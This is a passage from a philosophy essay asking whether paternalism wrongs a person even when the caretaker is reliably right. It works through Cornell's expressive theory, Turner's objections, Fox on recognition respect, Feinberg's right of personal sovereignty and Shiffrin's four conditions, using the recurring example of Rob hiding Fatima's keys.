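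Cornell thinks that what an act expresses depends on which justifications are available for it. When a government moves the clocks forward in summer, it gets people out of bed earlier for their own benefit. But someone who has to work nine to five can't shift her day alone, so the government can say that it doesn't doubt her judgment. By contrast, Cornell thinks a helmet law implies that riders will choose badly, even if its supporters want only to save money on health care.

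### What Cornell says about true insults

A paternalist who has read the psychology of decision-making might reply that he does know better. Cornell answers that truth is a complete defence to libel but not to an insult. Nobody would tell the Queen of England that she had a stain on her clothes, for example. Cornell concedes that "It's true, but don't say it out loud" sounds like an odd complaint, and suggests instead that respecting someone means looking past her failings, or at least not asserting them in public. So a paternalist can insult Fatima even if she really is bad at protecting her hearing. One can even be objectionably paternalistic towards someone who definitely can't choose for herself, by helping her condescendingly.

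This complaint holds whether or not the paternalist is right, but it covers less than one might expect, because Cornell also thinks people should be humble about their own judgment. If Cornell's wife occasionally makes him eat healthier food, he has no cause to object, though he would if a customer at the next table in a café suggested it. Someone can claim to have less of a sweet tooth than his friend and still regard her as an equal. Paternalism becomes objectionable when it begins to imply that the paternalist is superior in general.

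Bishop (2024), in *Adding Insult to Injury*, makes a similar point in discussing whether censorship insults citizens. A supervisor who knows that a doctoral thesis is hard to write and that mistakes are part of the process doesn't insult the student by marking dozens of faults. The subject also matters, since most people would mind being told that they can't look after their own children more than that they need help to drive safely.

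By these standards, Rob may have done nothing wrong. He is a friend who hides the keys once and claims to know better only about earplugs. Under Cornell's theory, there is a much stronger objection to a caretaker who is reliably right about Fatima's hearing, savings, friends and love life, and who acts on all of it. Her complaint gets stronger as the caretaker becomes right about more things, because each intervention adds to the message that she can't run her life, and the caretaker can't defend itself by pointing out that the message is true.

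In the examples of true insults, the speaker is not entitled to comment, which makes them less helpful to the theory. The man objects when the stranger in the street raises his weight because it is none of the stranger's business. If his doctor mentions it at a check-up, her remark is just as true and unflattering, but he has no grievance unless she is rude about it.

### A caretaker who acts unseen

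If paternalism consists in expressing something, it seems that nobody can practise it in secret. Turner imagines a government with a long record of leaving people to run their own lives. Its ministers come to believe that citizens don't know what is good for them, and they start passing laws on that basis. They know how voters would react, so they give some other plausible reason for each law, and citizens believe them because of the government's record. Nobody could reasonably take the laws as a comment on anyone's judgment, so the laws don't express one. On Cornell's theory, the ministers are guilty of deception but not of paternalism, and an insider who denounced their paternalism would be mistaken.

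A caretaker can exploit the same gap. Suppose Rob leaves everyone's keys alone and buys the last tickets before Fatima gets to the counter. She finds the concert sold out and goes home, and Rob tells nobody. His act expresses nothing to anyone, so on the expressive theory he has not been paternalistic. Yet the theory counts the ranger as paternalistic, though he never gave the climbers a thought. If Rob did this every week for ten years, and did it well, he would be running a good part of Fatima's life, and on this theory she would still have no complaint of paternalism against him. A very capable caretaker would presumably find it easiest to stay out of sight, so the theory fails in the cases where people worried about such caretakers would most want it to work.

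Cornell could reply that an act means whatever it would convey to a fully informed observer. Someone who knew about the tickets would see what Rob thought of Fatima's judgment. But a fully informed observer would also know about the lichens, so Cornell would have to give up the ranger example. The reply also makes the meaning of Rob's act depend on why he did it. Turner points out that if policies are insulting because a negative judgment motivates them, the theory is about motives, which Cornell was trying to avoid.

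Turner's other main objection is that, if the expressive theory is true, a government could remove the wrong of paternalism through public relations. It might spend years persuading its citizens that looking after them is how a government shows respect. They would still complain when it was incompetent or overstepped its authority, but they would no longer find it insulting to hear that the state knows better. The laws would restrict them as much as before, and the ministers' motives would be the same. If the campaign sounds sinister, Turner says, we can suppose that the government changed people's minds in good faith, through decades of open debate. Similarly, if Rob spent a year teaching Fatima to regard hidden keys as a sign of affection, that would hardly make it all right to hide them.

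One might insist that these citizens ought to feel insulted, whether or not they do. Turner answers that the real objection must then be to whatever ought to insult them. A better reply is that taking over a role that properly belongs to someone else is itself an insult, whatever people have learned to think of it. Cornell's definition already mentions matters within the other person's control. But as Turner notes, we would then need an account of what properly belongs to each person, and that account would explain what makes the paternalism wrong.

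Turner presents all this as a cumulative case and expects Cornell's sympathisers to accept some of the implications. They can fairly say that conventions change what counts as an insult. Whether it is rude to use a stranger's first name, for example, varies from place to place. But it is harder to believe that a change of convention could settle whether someone else may decide where Fatima spends her evenings.

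The word "express" is also ambiguous. Someone who slams down a book in anger expresses a feeling he really has, which Turner calls factive expression. Cornell's theory is about non-factive expression, as when flying the Confederate battle flag expresses contempt for black Americans even if the person flying it feels none. Turner thinks that people who resent paternalism are mostly asking, "Is that how you think of me?!", and that if they learn it isn't, they usually have little left to resent. The husband who hides his wife's phone is disturbing because he really does seem to regard her as "an object to be managed". He could be right about her working hours and still be wrong to regard her that way. In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner likewise distinguishes a government's judgment that it can do better for people from the attitude that it is better than they are.

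### Two kinds of respect, and a burglar

The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes recognition respect, which is owed to a person for her status, from appraisal respect, which is esteem for how well she does something. Fox illustrates the difference with Serena Williams, who deserves far more appraisal respect for her tennis than Fox does, though both have the same moral standing and the same claim to recognition respect. Anyone who denies that Williams is a great player is badly mistaken, but he has not wronged her and doesn't owe her an apology. So if Rob insults Fatima, he does so by failing to show her recognition respect, not by thinking poorly of how she looks after her ears.

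Shiffrin wrote that paternalism conveys a "special" insult to autonomous agents, but Fox argues that the insult, understood in this way, isn't special. A burglar who takes someone's television also treats its owner as though her rights didn't count, though she may be too frightened and angry to notice the insult at first. Fox considers the reply that the paternalist's disrespect is greater because looking after one's own welfare is the most important thing one has control over. Even if it is greater, that doesn't make it a different kind of insult, and a burglar could presumably match it. The paternalist's lack of both kinds of respect at once doesn't make the insult special either, because nobody has a moral claim to appraisal respect. Its absence may make the experience more unpleasant, but it adds nothing to the insult.

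Fox even thinks that the paternalist's insult is milder than the burglar's in one respect. The paternalist acts for Fatima's sake, and so acknowledges that she matters, whereas the burglar doesn't care about her at all. If the paternalist was wrong to interfere, his concern also partly excuses him. People often resent paternalism from friends more than from strangers, but Fox explains this by what they stand to lose. A friend who starts to pity Fatima may no longer be able to treat her as an equal, and she may fear for the friendship.

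For a complaint that has to survive the caretaker's being right, this is a considerable improvement on Quong's argument from moral status. Suppose the burglar is convinced that the owner watches too much television, and suppose he is right. He has insulted her just as much. Fatima can complain in the same way without showing that Rob misjudged either the concert or her. She doesn't need an audience either. A burglar who takes something that its owner never misses has still treated her rights as if they didn't count, and so has a caretaker who secretly buys up the tickets, if the decision was hers. (Fox follows David Archard in describing insults as expressive acts, so "disrespect" may be a better word than "insult" for what the unseen caretaker does.)

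But the burglar disrespects the owner only because the television is hers. A bailiff who takes it under a court order need not disrespect her, even if he shares the burglar's opinion of how she spends her evenings. Fox says that we secure one another's status as agents by drawing borders around the decisions that are exclusively ours. Interfering where someone ordinarily has the right to be in charge calls her status into question. So to show that Rob disrespected her, Fatima must first show that the decision was hers to make. The insult no longer depends on a false belief, but it now presupposes a right that it can't explain.

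The two versions of Groll's story show that the idea of recognition respect does not settle how far Fatima's domain extends. When Rob hides his own keys, he takes nothing of hers. If her domain covers only her body and belongings, he has not disrespected her, however much he treats her like a child. But he may have if it also includes a claim that others not take over managing her hearing.

The caretaker's accuracy can also matter to whether Fatima keeps control of her own choices. Fox thinks that people control a sphere only while they meet certain conditions. Sufficiently bad parents forfeit the right to make decisions for their children, and a conference questioner who rambles for long enough forfeits the floor. A caretaker with good evidence might ask how badly Fatima has to choose before she forfeits control too. Neither example shows that a person can forfeit control over her own good,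 because parents lose their rights for what they do to their children, and the questioner is using up other people's time. But anyone who relies on recognition respect still needs a reason not to extend the examples to Fatima's case.

It is also unclear whether Fox would want the complaint to survive in every case. Fox calls the wrong of paternalism only prima facie, so it may turn out not to be there. According to Fox, someone who locks away the brandy and firearms of a friend who is feeling low has done the right thing and has no reason for remorse. Yet Fox also says that the presumptive wrong of the insult remains even when an intervention is justified. The friend may not be choosing competently that evening, in which case his situation is no guide to Fatima's. For her complaint to stand against a caretaker who was right to step in, the wrong has to be pro tanto, meaning that it remains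 even when outweighed.

### Whether disrespect depends on autonomy

Quong's argument may rely on the same hidden support. In *The Problem of Paternal Motives*, Mills (2013) asks whether accounts based on the paternalist's motives can explain the source of paternalism's distinctive disrespect. Mills concludes that Quong's appeal to moral status succeeds only when it draws on the rival argument from personal autonomy. Fatima's case suggests why. If Rob's accurate opinion doesn't affect her status as a citizen, the only thing left to object to is that he acted on it in her place. To explain why that is disrespectful, Quong needs a claim about how to treat people who can form and pursue plans, and the obvious one is that we should let them pursue their own.

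Turner offers a more general explanation of why insult and loss of autonomy so often go together. Respect is partly a set of social practices for keeping our distance. We draw boundaries around ourselves and expect others to have a special reason for crossing them, and one point of these practices is to protect our autonomy. So the same acts will usually be both disrespectful and damaging to autonomy, and they are disrespectful because they do that damage.

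Turner measures a loss of autonomy by how many choices an intervention affects, how valuable the lost options are and how forceful the intervention is. Cornell's two husbands look different by this measure. The sailing weekend interrupts the first wife's work for a few days, whereas the second wife has lost control of how her working life is organised. So one can think the second husband's behaviour worse without appealing to what it expresses.

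A single intervention can also do great damage. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, Edward Casaubon leaves his widow his estate on condition that she does not marry Will Ladislaw. Cornell uses the will to show how much more a condition hurts when it singles someone out. Turner observes that the condition also burdens one of the most important choices of the widow's life. Both explanations seem right about Casaubon's will, which did wound his widow. Only Turner's helps much with the case of the unseen caretaker, because Fatima loses the same choices whether or not she finds out.

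### Whether standing by can be disrespectful

People who refuse to interfere can also be accused of disrespect. If Fatima is about to do something very imprudent and Rob stands by, he may be disregarding her moral worth, since treating someone with equal respect and concern includes caring what happens to her. On this view, respect sometimes requires paternalism. The accusation is more serious when the bystander's judgment is accurate. A caretaker who knows that the concert will make her deaf can't excuse himself, as an ordinary friend could, by saying he wasn't sure it would do any harm.

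Yet Rob can try to help without hiding the keys. He can argue with her, buy her earplugs and offer to take her to something quieter, and then let her go. He has a good reason to do something, but it is not yet a reason to overrule her. Even if it sometimes is, her complaint may still stand. Rob might fail her if he does nothing and wrong her if he hides the keys, in which case he has to choose the lesser wrong.

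Midtgaard (2022), in *Self-Respect Paternalism*, defends a narrower class of interventions. If many women declined to vote because they thought men mattered more, for example, legislators might make voting compulsory for them to strengthen their self-respect. Self-respect here means recognition respect for oneself. A person lacks it if she fails to see that her rights and interests count equally with other people's, or if she knows they do but, out of timidity or laziness, acts as though they did not. A reckless motorcyclist who never doubts his own worth does not lack it, and there is no sign that Fatima lacks it either.

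Midtgaard argues that infringing someone's autonomy is not insulting, all things considered, if it is necessary to establish or preserve important aspects of that autonomy and has a respectful egalitarian rationale. People who think their own good hardly matters will get little value from pursuing it, and on some accounts of autonomy they are not fully autonomous. Legislators who infringe the autonomy of women who think this way can truthfully tell them that they count for as much as anyone else. The legislators need not think the women irrational or weak-willed.

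These legislators rate the women's worth more highly than the women do, and by hypothesis they are right. Midtgaard still grants that they treat the women with some disrespect, because they claim to understand the women's worth better than the women do and then take over a matter that is ordinarily the women's to control. The policy remains pro tanto wrong, and Midtgaard argues only that its egalitarian merits outweigh the wrong. So a defender of paternalism can accept that the complaint of disrespect can hold even when the judgment is both accurate and flattering.

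The hardest case for Midtgaard is a woman who, after careful thought, joins a religion that teaches that men's interests count for more than women's. If legislators compelled her to vote, she would probably feel insulted. Midtgaard replies that the compulsion is an insult only if she has good reason to take it as one. But she may have good reason, because she thought the matter through and her religion is hers to choose. Midtgaard answers that a person needs certain egalitarian beliefs about herself to be autonomous. This makes her autonomy depend partly on reaching the right conclusion about her own worth, and anyone who values autonomy because it lets people reach their own conclusions has reason to reject that requirement.

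## Feinberg's right of personal sovereignty

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, lists four meanings of personal autonomy: the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, and the sovereign authority to govern oneself. The capacity comes in degrees, and Fatima may have less of it than Rob where ears are concerned. The authority is a right, which Feinberg calls absolute within a person's own boundaries. Fatima needs enough capacity to be competent, but someone with more of it doesn't thereby get a say in her decisions. If autonomy requires certain correct beliefs, a woman can lose some of it by thinking badly about herself, but she can't lose her sovereign authority that way.

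### The model of national sovereignty

Feinberg models personal sovereignty on the sovereignty of states. A government that grants home rule to a region can take those powers back, because they are only a privilege. A sovereign state holds its powers by right, not as a grant from a higher authority. He observes that nobody seriously questions that Peru alone may govern Peru. One might add that nobody makes this right depend on whether a neighbour would govern Peru better.

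Feinberg thinks individuals have at least as good a claim to sovereignty as nations do. A nation is a collection of people who share a culture or a history and have set up a system of law over a territory, while a person is a collection of memories, loyalties, preferences and opinions, and most people are much more unified than nations. Feinberg thinks that where the comparison fails, it fails in the individual's favour. A state's neighbours may intervene if it starts to exterminate part of its population, because the victims have rights of their own. Nobody has the same reason to stop a woman who chooses to have an organ removed, since her organs have no rights against her.

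Stick (1988), in *Book Review*, questions Feinberg's analogy between personal and national sovereignty. He doubts that people are enough like nations, since individuals depend on one another far more than nations do. He also doubts that national sovereignty is a moral ideal worth copying, because governments' insistence on it seems to him the largest single reason why international law and morality remain so poor. He suspects that the analogy gets its credibility from the rejection of paternalism that Feinberg wants it to support.

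This seems a fair criticism of the analogy as an argument. But Feinberg says he can't demonstrate the doctrine, and hopes only that readers will recognise in it something of their attitude to themselves. The analogy is still useful as a description of a right that doesn't depend on how well its holder uses it. Stick grants that national sovereignty protects choice "in its full arbitrariness", and so fits a rejection of paternalism. If we instead valued the rationality of people's choices, as Kant did, we might interfere whenever someone failed to choose the most rational option.

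### What belongs to the domain

How much the right protects Fatima depends on how far her domain extends. Feinberg begins with the body. A person's consent is necessary and sufficient for what others may do to it, so a surgeon violates her sovereignty by operating against her will, and the state violates it by forbidding a sterilisation that she wants and a surgeon is willing to perform. Feinberg also includes some breathing space around the body, though almost none in a busy street, as well as land, belongings and control over personal information. The most basic part of the right is deciding how to live, including what to study, which career to enter, whether and whom to marry, and whether to have children.

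Feinberg starts from Mill's distinction to draw the outer boundary of personal sovereignty, separating decisions that chiefly affect the person who makes them from decisions that directly affect others. One of his examples is a bachelor who works hard all day, drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and gets up fresh the next morning. The bachelor does less for the economy than he might, neglects his talents, saddens the colleagues who like him and sets a bad example to anyone who knows about the drinking. Feinberg thinks these effects together are still too indirect to take the drinking out of the man's domain. He adds that it would be preposterous for one country to invade another for making its neighbours sad.

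Circumstances can move the boundary of personal sovereignty. In *Harm to Self*, the third volume of his treatise on the moral limits of the criminal law, Feinberg (1986) imagines settlers defending a fort. The men are firing, the women are loading the muskets and the children are putting out fires. One of the men, called John Wayne, grows bored and depressed and announces that he is going off to kill himself. He says his life is his own business, but in that fort it isn't.

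Fatima's deafness would sadden her friends and cause other people some trouble, but these effects are like those of the bachelor's drinking. Even a caretaker that could trace them all would not have found that her decision directly affects other people's interests.

### Why a small intrusion still violates the right

Feinberg says that sovereignty within its domain is "an all or nothing concept". A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty, and so does a squadron of jet fighters over its capital, though the jets are a much more serious matter. A government that respects its neighbour's sovereignty won't defend the boat by saying that the intrusion was trivial and the fishing efficient. For Feinberg, the only thing a nation may weigh against another's sovereignty is its own sovereignty, for instance in self-defence.

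The same reasoning applies to laws that make drivers fasten seat belts or hunters wear red shirts. If these choices belong to a person's sovereign domain, a legislator can't justify the laws by saying that they are minor invasions that save lives. Feinberg says that liberals who don't want to oppose seat belt laws can instead draw the domain more narrowly, so that sovereignty protects only the critical decisions of a life.

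Under the narrower domain, Fatima's complaint may be weaker if her choice is described as going to one concert, which is hardly a critical life-decision. But deciding to risk going deaf may well be one. Rob will want to describe her choice in the second way, since the risk of deafness is his whole reason for hiding the keys. The more he stresses what is at stake for her, however, the clearer it becomes that even the narrower domain protects her decision.

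Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, calls absolute opposition to paternalism fanaticism, but Feinberg is not always as strict as the fishing boat case suggests. He discusses Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates. The young man signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. Years later, after losing his ideals, he asks her to consent.

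Feinberg thinks she clearly has a duty to refuse. Yet if refusing would make her husband permanently and severely miserable, she might still be right to give in, provided she admits that she is breaking faith with him. Feinberg says something similar about a man who has sold himself into slavery and regrets it. Rescuing him would be inconsistent with respecting his choice, but leaving him to suffer may be so inhumane "that it cannot rightly be done".

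In both cases the person now wants help, so Feinberg hasn't conceded that anyone may override Fatima, who doesn't want it. But he accepts that someone can act rightly and still violate a claim that autonomy supports. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that sovereignty outweighs every other kind of reason, and it suggests he could have treated the violation as a pro tanto wrong.

### Why her own good drops out

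Feinberg describes four ways of relating self-determination to a person's own good, and the case of a reliably correct caretaker shows how much they differ. One derives the right entirely from the good, so that people may choose for themselves only as far as doing so benefits them. On this view, which Feinberg thinks Mill mostly argued from, Fatima's right has no basis if the caretaker reliably serves her good better than she does.

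Feinberg finds hints in Mill of a bolder claim, that the harm of interfering always outweighs the harm it prevents. If that were true, a reliably correct caretaker would never interfere. Feinberg replies that Mill showed substituting someone else's judgment always does some harm, but could not show that this harm is always greater than the harm prevented. Others treat autonomy and well-being as separate values and balance them case by case. For them, it matters a good deal that Rob is right about Fatima's ears, because that determines how much of her well-being is at stake.

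Feinberg prefers, "at least initially", to treat the right as basic, deriving neither from a person's good nor from anything else. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The life that a person risks by her own rashness is her life, and it belongs to nobody else.
2. For that reason alone, she must be the one to decide what to do with it, where the decision doesn't directly involve other people's interests.
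3. So her authority to decide doesn't come from any good that deciding does her.
4. Showing that someone else would decide better for her therefore neither gives him the authority nor takes it from her.
5. So nobody may coerce her for her own good, and the decision is hers "for better or worse".

None of these steps depends on who knows best. Fatima's good still matters, and Rob can argue with her about it, but it doesn't affect who decides. Feinberg imagines a man who is dragged, struggling and kicking, over the border from a cruel police state into a liberal democracy. The man has more options than before, and his rescuers may be right that this is good for him in the long run. Feinberg says they have still violated his autonomy by forcing on him their "better conception of his own good".

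Most of Feinberg's argument depends on the move from ownership to an authority that does not depend on welfare. To support this move, he asks the reader to imagine being the person whose choice others want to block. If that person chooses something that is bad for him, he presumably didn't choose it because it was bad, since that would be so irrational that we would doubt the choice was voluntary. He may have a fact wrong, and would then be glad to be corrected. He may disagree with the others about where his interests lie or which risks are reasonable given his values, and would then not be glad if they overruled him. Or he may knowingly give up some of his own good for other people, for a cause or for something he wants now.

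People's dislike of being overruled doesn't show much, since they also dislike paying their debts. Feinberg more usefully observes that someone may regret his choice without regretting that nobody forcibly prevented it. He now agrees with the caretaker about his welfare, and he is glad that it left him alone. Many people who have lost their hearing would not feel this way, but for those who do, the reason can't be that they think the caretaker was mistaken.

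A caretaker that can foresee a person's regret might claim to be protecting someone else, the person she will become. Donald Regan suggested this about a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet, has an accident and becomes prudent. He thought she is then a different person in the relevant respect, and deserves protection from her foolish earlier self. Feinberg answers that she keeps her name, her marriage and her debts, and that it would be more honest for the caretaker to admit to restraining her for her own good.

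Arneson applies Feinberg's view to young people who start smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older people tend to regret having started. On this view, the choice belongs to them as they are now, so even a correct prediction that they will regret it doesn't justify stopping them.

### Where the paternalist's accuracy comes back

The right protects only voluntary choices, so Feinberg accepts soft paternalism. Ignorance, coercion, derangement and drugs reduce voluntariness. He says a choice that results from them may be as alien to a person as somebody else's choice, so blocking it does not overrule her. He wants the law to consider whether the choice is truly hers, not whether it is wise. Arneson thinks this exaggerates how alien such choices are, since a person's settled character may include a tendency to decide on impulse.

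Being well informed gives a caretaker no advantage in recognizing some of these conditions. Anyone can see that something is wrong with a normally calm man who has taken hard drugs and, in a sudden frenzy, seizes a butcher's knife to cut his own throat. Ignorance is different, because the caretaker nearly always knows something that the person doesn't.

The man at Mill's unsafe bridge, who speaks only Japanese, has chosen to get to the other side, but he hasn't voluntarily chosen to risk his life unless he knows that the bridge may collapse. Suppose a bystander is holding him back when someone who speaks Japanese arrives. If the man is surprised to learn of the danger and thanks them, the disagreement is over. If he says he knew about the bridge and is in a hurry, they must let him go, even though they are right that he would do better to walk to the next bridge.

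Perfect information would give the bystander less reason to interfere here. Someone who can't tell what people know may have to stop everyone who approaches the bridge. A caretaker that knows what each person believes is justified in stopping only those who are unaware of the danger. If it speaks Japanese, it can shout a warning instead of stopping them.

### A smoker who knows the statistics

The warning works at the bridge because the man lacks one fact and believes it when he hears it. A smoker may be harder to inform. She can say what proportion of people who smoke as much as she does will die of it, but she thinks the figure doesn't apply to her because her grandmother smoked until she was ninety. Suppose her true risk, given her history, is one in two, but she puts it at one in ten. She shrugged when the caretaker told her the true risk and showed her the evidence.

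According to Arneson, Feinberg counts a choice as less than fully voluntary if the person makes it under duress, in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking or without careful consideration. A mistake about a relevant fact or an error in reasoning also makes a choice less voluntary, and the smoker has made both. The caretaker has no right to overrule her on how much risk a cigarette's pleasure is worth, since that depends on her values, but the size of the risk is a matter of fact. Feinberg assumed that someone who had a fact wrong would welcome a correction, but the smoker doesn't.

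Much seems to depend on what she would do if she believed the caretaker. If she would smoke even at a risk of one in two, her mistake doesn't affect her choice, and correcting it would not make the choice more her own. If she would stop, her smoking doesn't reflect her own view of what the pleasure is worth. The caretaker can then claim to be carrying out her real choice, which is how Feinberg describes the purpose of soft paternalism.

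A reliably correct caretaker knows what a person would do, whereas a friend or a legislature can usually only guess. When she complains that the decision was hers to make, the caretaker can answer that she hasn't really made one, but not that it judges better than she does.

### How many choices a perfectly informed caretaker could set aside

If the right protected only fully voluntary choices, it would protect very few, because people order dinner without much thought, buy houses while excited and book holidays with false beliefs about the weather. Feinberg therefore requires only that a choice be voluntary enough, and Arneson explains that how much is enough depends on how large and irreversible the harm might be. This standard still protects the choice of dinner. But the decisions Feinberg considers most basic to the right, such as marrying and having children, can also do people the greatest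 and most lasting harm, so they must meet a higher standard. Few people who marry know everything the caretaker knows about their future husband or wife.

A defender of Feinberg could answer that someone who marries knows she doesn't know everything and accepts the unknowns, as someone who buys an old house without a survey accepts that it may have damp. That seems right, and it protects many ordinary choices, including Fatima's if she understands that she may go deaf and has decided to risk it. But it doesn't protect people who are confident and wrong, like the smoker and many newlyweds.

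Feinberg also says that self-rule would mean little without "a right to err", to decide foolishly and to take big risks. He therefore can't treat everything the caretaker knows as a fact of which the person is ignorant. If a woman counts as ignorant because she doesn't foresee how she will feel about her husband in ten years, then almost every bad choice involves ignorance, and the right to err protects hardly any of them. Feinberg has to distinguish lacking a fact, as the man on the bridge does, from judging badly with the facts at hand, as the woman who misjudges her fiancé does. The smoker is much harder to classify, because she has the general facts but draws the wrong conclusion about herself.

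The variable standard doesn't help draw this distinction. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock object that it goes back to balancing self-determination against well-being, which Feinberg meant to exclude. If Fatima's choice must be more voluntary when she risks deafness than when she risks a headache, then whether she has the right at all depends partly on concern for her welfare.

The natural defence of requiring riskier choices to be more voluntary is that it is a precaution. Outsiders can't see exactly how voluntary a choice is, so they should check more carefully when a mistake could let someone die by accident. This is good advice for doctors and legislators. But on this defence, a caretaker that already knows how voluntary a choice is should apply the same threshold of voluntariness to smoking as to choosing dinner.

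Sovereignty, rather than welfare, could be a reason to require that a choice be more fully a person's own when it determines more of her life, but this doesn't justify a standard of voluntariness that varies with harm. A patient who accepts a safe, life-saving operation determines as much of her future as one who refuses it. The varying standard still demands more voluntariness from the patient who refuses, because only refusal threatens her with serious harm. Against a reliably correct caretaker, Feinberg would do better to use a fixed threshold, although some people would then do themselves terrible harm by choices that were only moderately voluntary.

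A duty to inform limits the caretaker more effectively. If ignorance is the only defect in a choice, informing the person removes the reason to interfere. Feinberg gives the example of someone who agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and ill-informed. Others may prevent the transaction overnight, but if he agrees again in the morning, sober and fully informed, only a hard paternalist could still object. In most decisions about marriage and careers, the caretaker would likewise have to say what it knows and then let the person decide.

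Feinberg would permit more than a friendly warning. He says that a stricter anti-paternalist might reject compulsory education about risks, official tests of whether people understand those risks, and licences for dangerous activities, which implies that his own view allows them. The state could then require the smoker to attend a class and pass a test before she buys cigarettes, though she already knows the statistics and would pass easily.

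If passing the test is enough, the caretaker has to let her smoke, although it knows that she misjudges her own risk. If passing isn't enough, because she doesn't believe the answers apply to her, the caretaker may keep the cigarettes from her until she agrees with it. An intervention that Feinberg meant to be temporary could then last for the rest of her life. Letting her smoke seems closer to what he intended, since he insists that a choice can be voluntary even if others think the reasons for it are poor. Otherwise she would have a right to decide only while she accepted the caretaker's estimate of her risk.

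Hard anti-paternalism, which Arneson thinks Feinberg dismisses too quickly, would avoid these difficulties by dropping most of the voluntariness requirement. On this view, a competent adult's choice stands as long as nobody has coerced her and she doesn't wrongfully harm others. The caretaker could not use her ignorance as grounds for overriding her choice, however much it knew. But under the same rule, the bystanders at the bridge would have to let the man walk onto it even though he didn't know it might collapse.

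### Acts that restrict nobody's liberty

Feinberg is mainly concerned with what the state may make a crime. He agrees that a doctor acts paternalistically if he prescribes a placebo to an anxious patient, or tells a dying mother that her son is doing well when he knows the son has just been killed. But he sets such cases aside because they involve no coercion. Arneson notes that Feinberg also accepts that concern for smokers' health may influence the tax on cigarettes. Arneson finds no clear answer in Feinberg on whether a private person may exaggerate the dangers to discourage a friend from smoking.

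The right of sovereignty binds friends as well as governments. Rob violates it when he hides Fatima's keys, because they belong to her and he is trying to stop her from acting on a decision within her domain. When he hides his own keys, he is more like a surgeon who declines to operate. Feinberg gives a patient the right to an operation she chooses only if a surgeon is willing to perform it, since other people are sovereign too. By the same reasoning, Fatima has no claim to Rob's car.

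Secretly buying the last concert tickets is a similar case. It leaves her with fewer options, but Feinberg distinguishes having options from having the right to decide, and the tickets were never hers. On his model, a country that closes its own ports to a neighbour for the neighbour's good has not crossed the neighbour's border. Groll later extended the idea of sovereignty to acts that restrict no liberty.

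## Shiffrin on intruding into another person's domain

On Feinberg's model, Malcolm crosses no border when he buys up his brother Angus's favourite cigarettes, because the cartons are for sale, he pays for them, and Angus may still smoke any he can find. Yet Angus might reasonably feel that Malcolm had taken over something that was Angus's to manage. Seana Shiffrin influentially explained this kind of complaint in a 2000 essay on contract law. Her explanation combines an insult view with a trespass account, which holds that it is wrong to enter or take over a sphere that is properly another person's to control.

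### Her four conditions

Groll quotes Shiffrin's characterisation of paternalism in full. It covers omissions as well as acts, and it has four conditions for saying that A behaves paternalistically towards B:

1. A aims to affect B or B's legitimate sphere of agency, or aims to avoid affecting them.
2. In doing so, A substitutes his own judgment or agency for B's.
3. The behaviour concerns B's own interests, or other matters that are legitimately B's to control.
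4. A behaves this way because he thinks that his judgment or agency in those matters is, or probably is, superior to B's in some respect.

Because A must have an aim, a side effect isn't enough. Someone who buys the last of Angus's brand for a party leaves the same gap on the shelf, but he isn't treating Angus paternalistically. But refusing to help can be enough. Begon describes Shiffrin's example of someone who won't help a friend build shelves because he thinks it would be good for the friend to learn carpentry and doesn't trust him to learn it without a push. Refusing because helping was inconvenient would not be paternalistic.

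A can also aim to keep things as they are. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, builds on Shiffrin's work and gives the example of withholding information from someone for her own benefit. She deliberates and chooses as she would have anyway, which is what the paternalist wanted.

Shiffrin mentions agency as well as judgment because a person can judge well and still fail to act on her judgment. Angus has judged that he should stop smoking, and Malcolm agrees. Malcolm doubts only that Angus will manage it, so he relies on his own efforts instead of Angus's willpower. On Shiffrin's view, hiding someone's cigarettes without permission is paternalistic even if she has said that she wants to give up. Reasoning with her is not, because it leaves the judgment to her. (George Tsai has objected that offering reasons can be paternalistic too, if it pre-empts her own deliberation.)

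A paternalist can even give someone more freedom. Suppose a person asks not to have an option because she fears giving in to it, and others give it to her anyway because they think the test will improve her character. Shiffrin thinks this can be paternalistic, because they have replaced her judgment about which options to face with their own.

The condition that the matter be legitimately B's to control involves rights. Shiffrin says a full account of paternalism will depend on an account of autonomy rights that specifies what generally falls within an agent's proper domain "just in virtue of being an agent". She admits that excluding children will seem very counterintuitive to people who regard caring for them as the standard case of justified paternalism.

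The paternalist's belief in her own superiority can be modest. Cholbi points out that it may cover money but not food, and that she need not think she is very good with money. The condition doesn't require the belief to be false, so a caretaker who is reliably right meets it as easily as a conceited one.

### Why the paternalist need not be benevolent

Nearly every other definition requires the paternalist to act for the other person's good. Shiffrin drops this requirement because she thinks the same insult occurs without it. In her best-known example, which Fox retells, an audience member at a philosophy conference is asking an important question badly. Another philosopher worries that the speaker will never address the question unless somebody asks it properly, so she interrupts the questioner and asks it herself, much more clearly. Shiffrin stipulates that the questioner has not gone on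 too long or broken any other convention, so he is still entitled to the floor.

The second philosopher may not care about the questioner at all. If she had interrupted because she was embarrassed for him and wanted his ordeal to end, her motive would be kinder, but she would still have taken over his exchange with the speaker because she thought she could conduct it better. A definition of paternalism that required benevolence would cover only the kinder interruption, although the questioner could make the same complaint about both.

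In another of Shiffrin's cases, a park ranger stops someone from making a difficult climb because the climber's spouse would be grief-stricken if the climb went wrong. Unlike Cornell's ranger with the lichens, this ranger is thinking about the climber, but she acts for the spouse's sake. The climber could fairly reply that he should decide how to weigh his marriage against his climbing.

Fox notes that Shiffrin's characterisation also implies that social workers treat parents paternalistically when they take children into care from a struggling household. The social workers act mainly for the children, but they have judged the parents unable to do something that parents ordinarily control, and have taken it over.

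The removal of children differs from the other cases on the accuracy test because parents have authority over their children largely for the children's sake, and can forfeit it. If the social workers are right about how bad things are, the matter may no longer be legitimately within the parents' control. The parents may still find the removal insulting, but they can object that someone has taken over their domain only if the social workers are mistaken. Rob can't defend himself as the social workers can unless he shows that Fatima has authority over her evenings only on condition that she spends them well.

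Dropping benevolence also changes what it means for the paternalist to be right. The questioner objects to the interruption because it was his turn to speak. He never claimed that the interruption was bad for him, and it may have been good for him, since he gets his answer and doesn't have to struggle on. If Fatima has the same kind of complaint, Rob can't answer it just by showing that he was right about her ears.

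### Three ways of failing to respect someone

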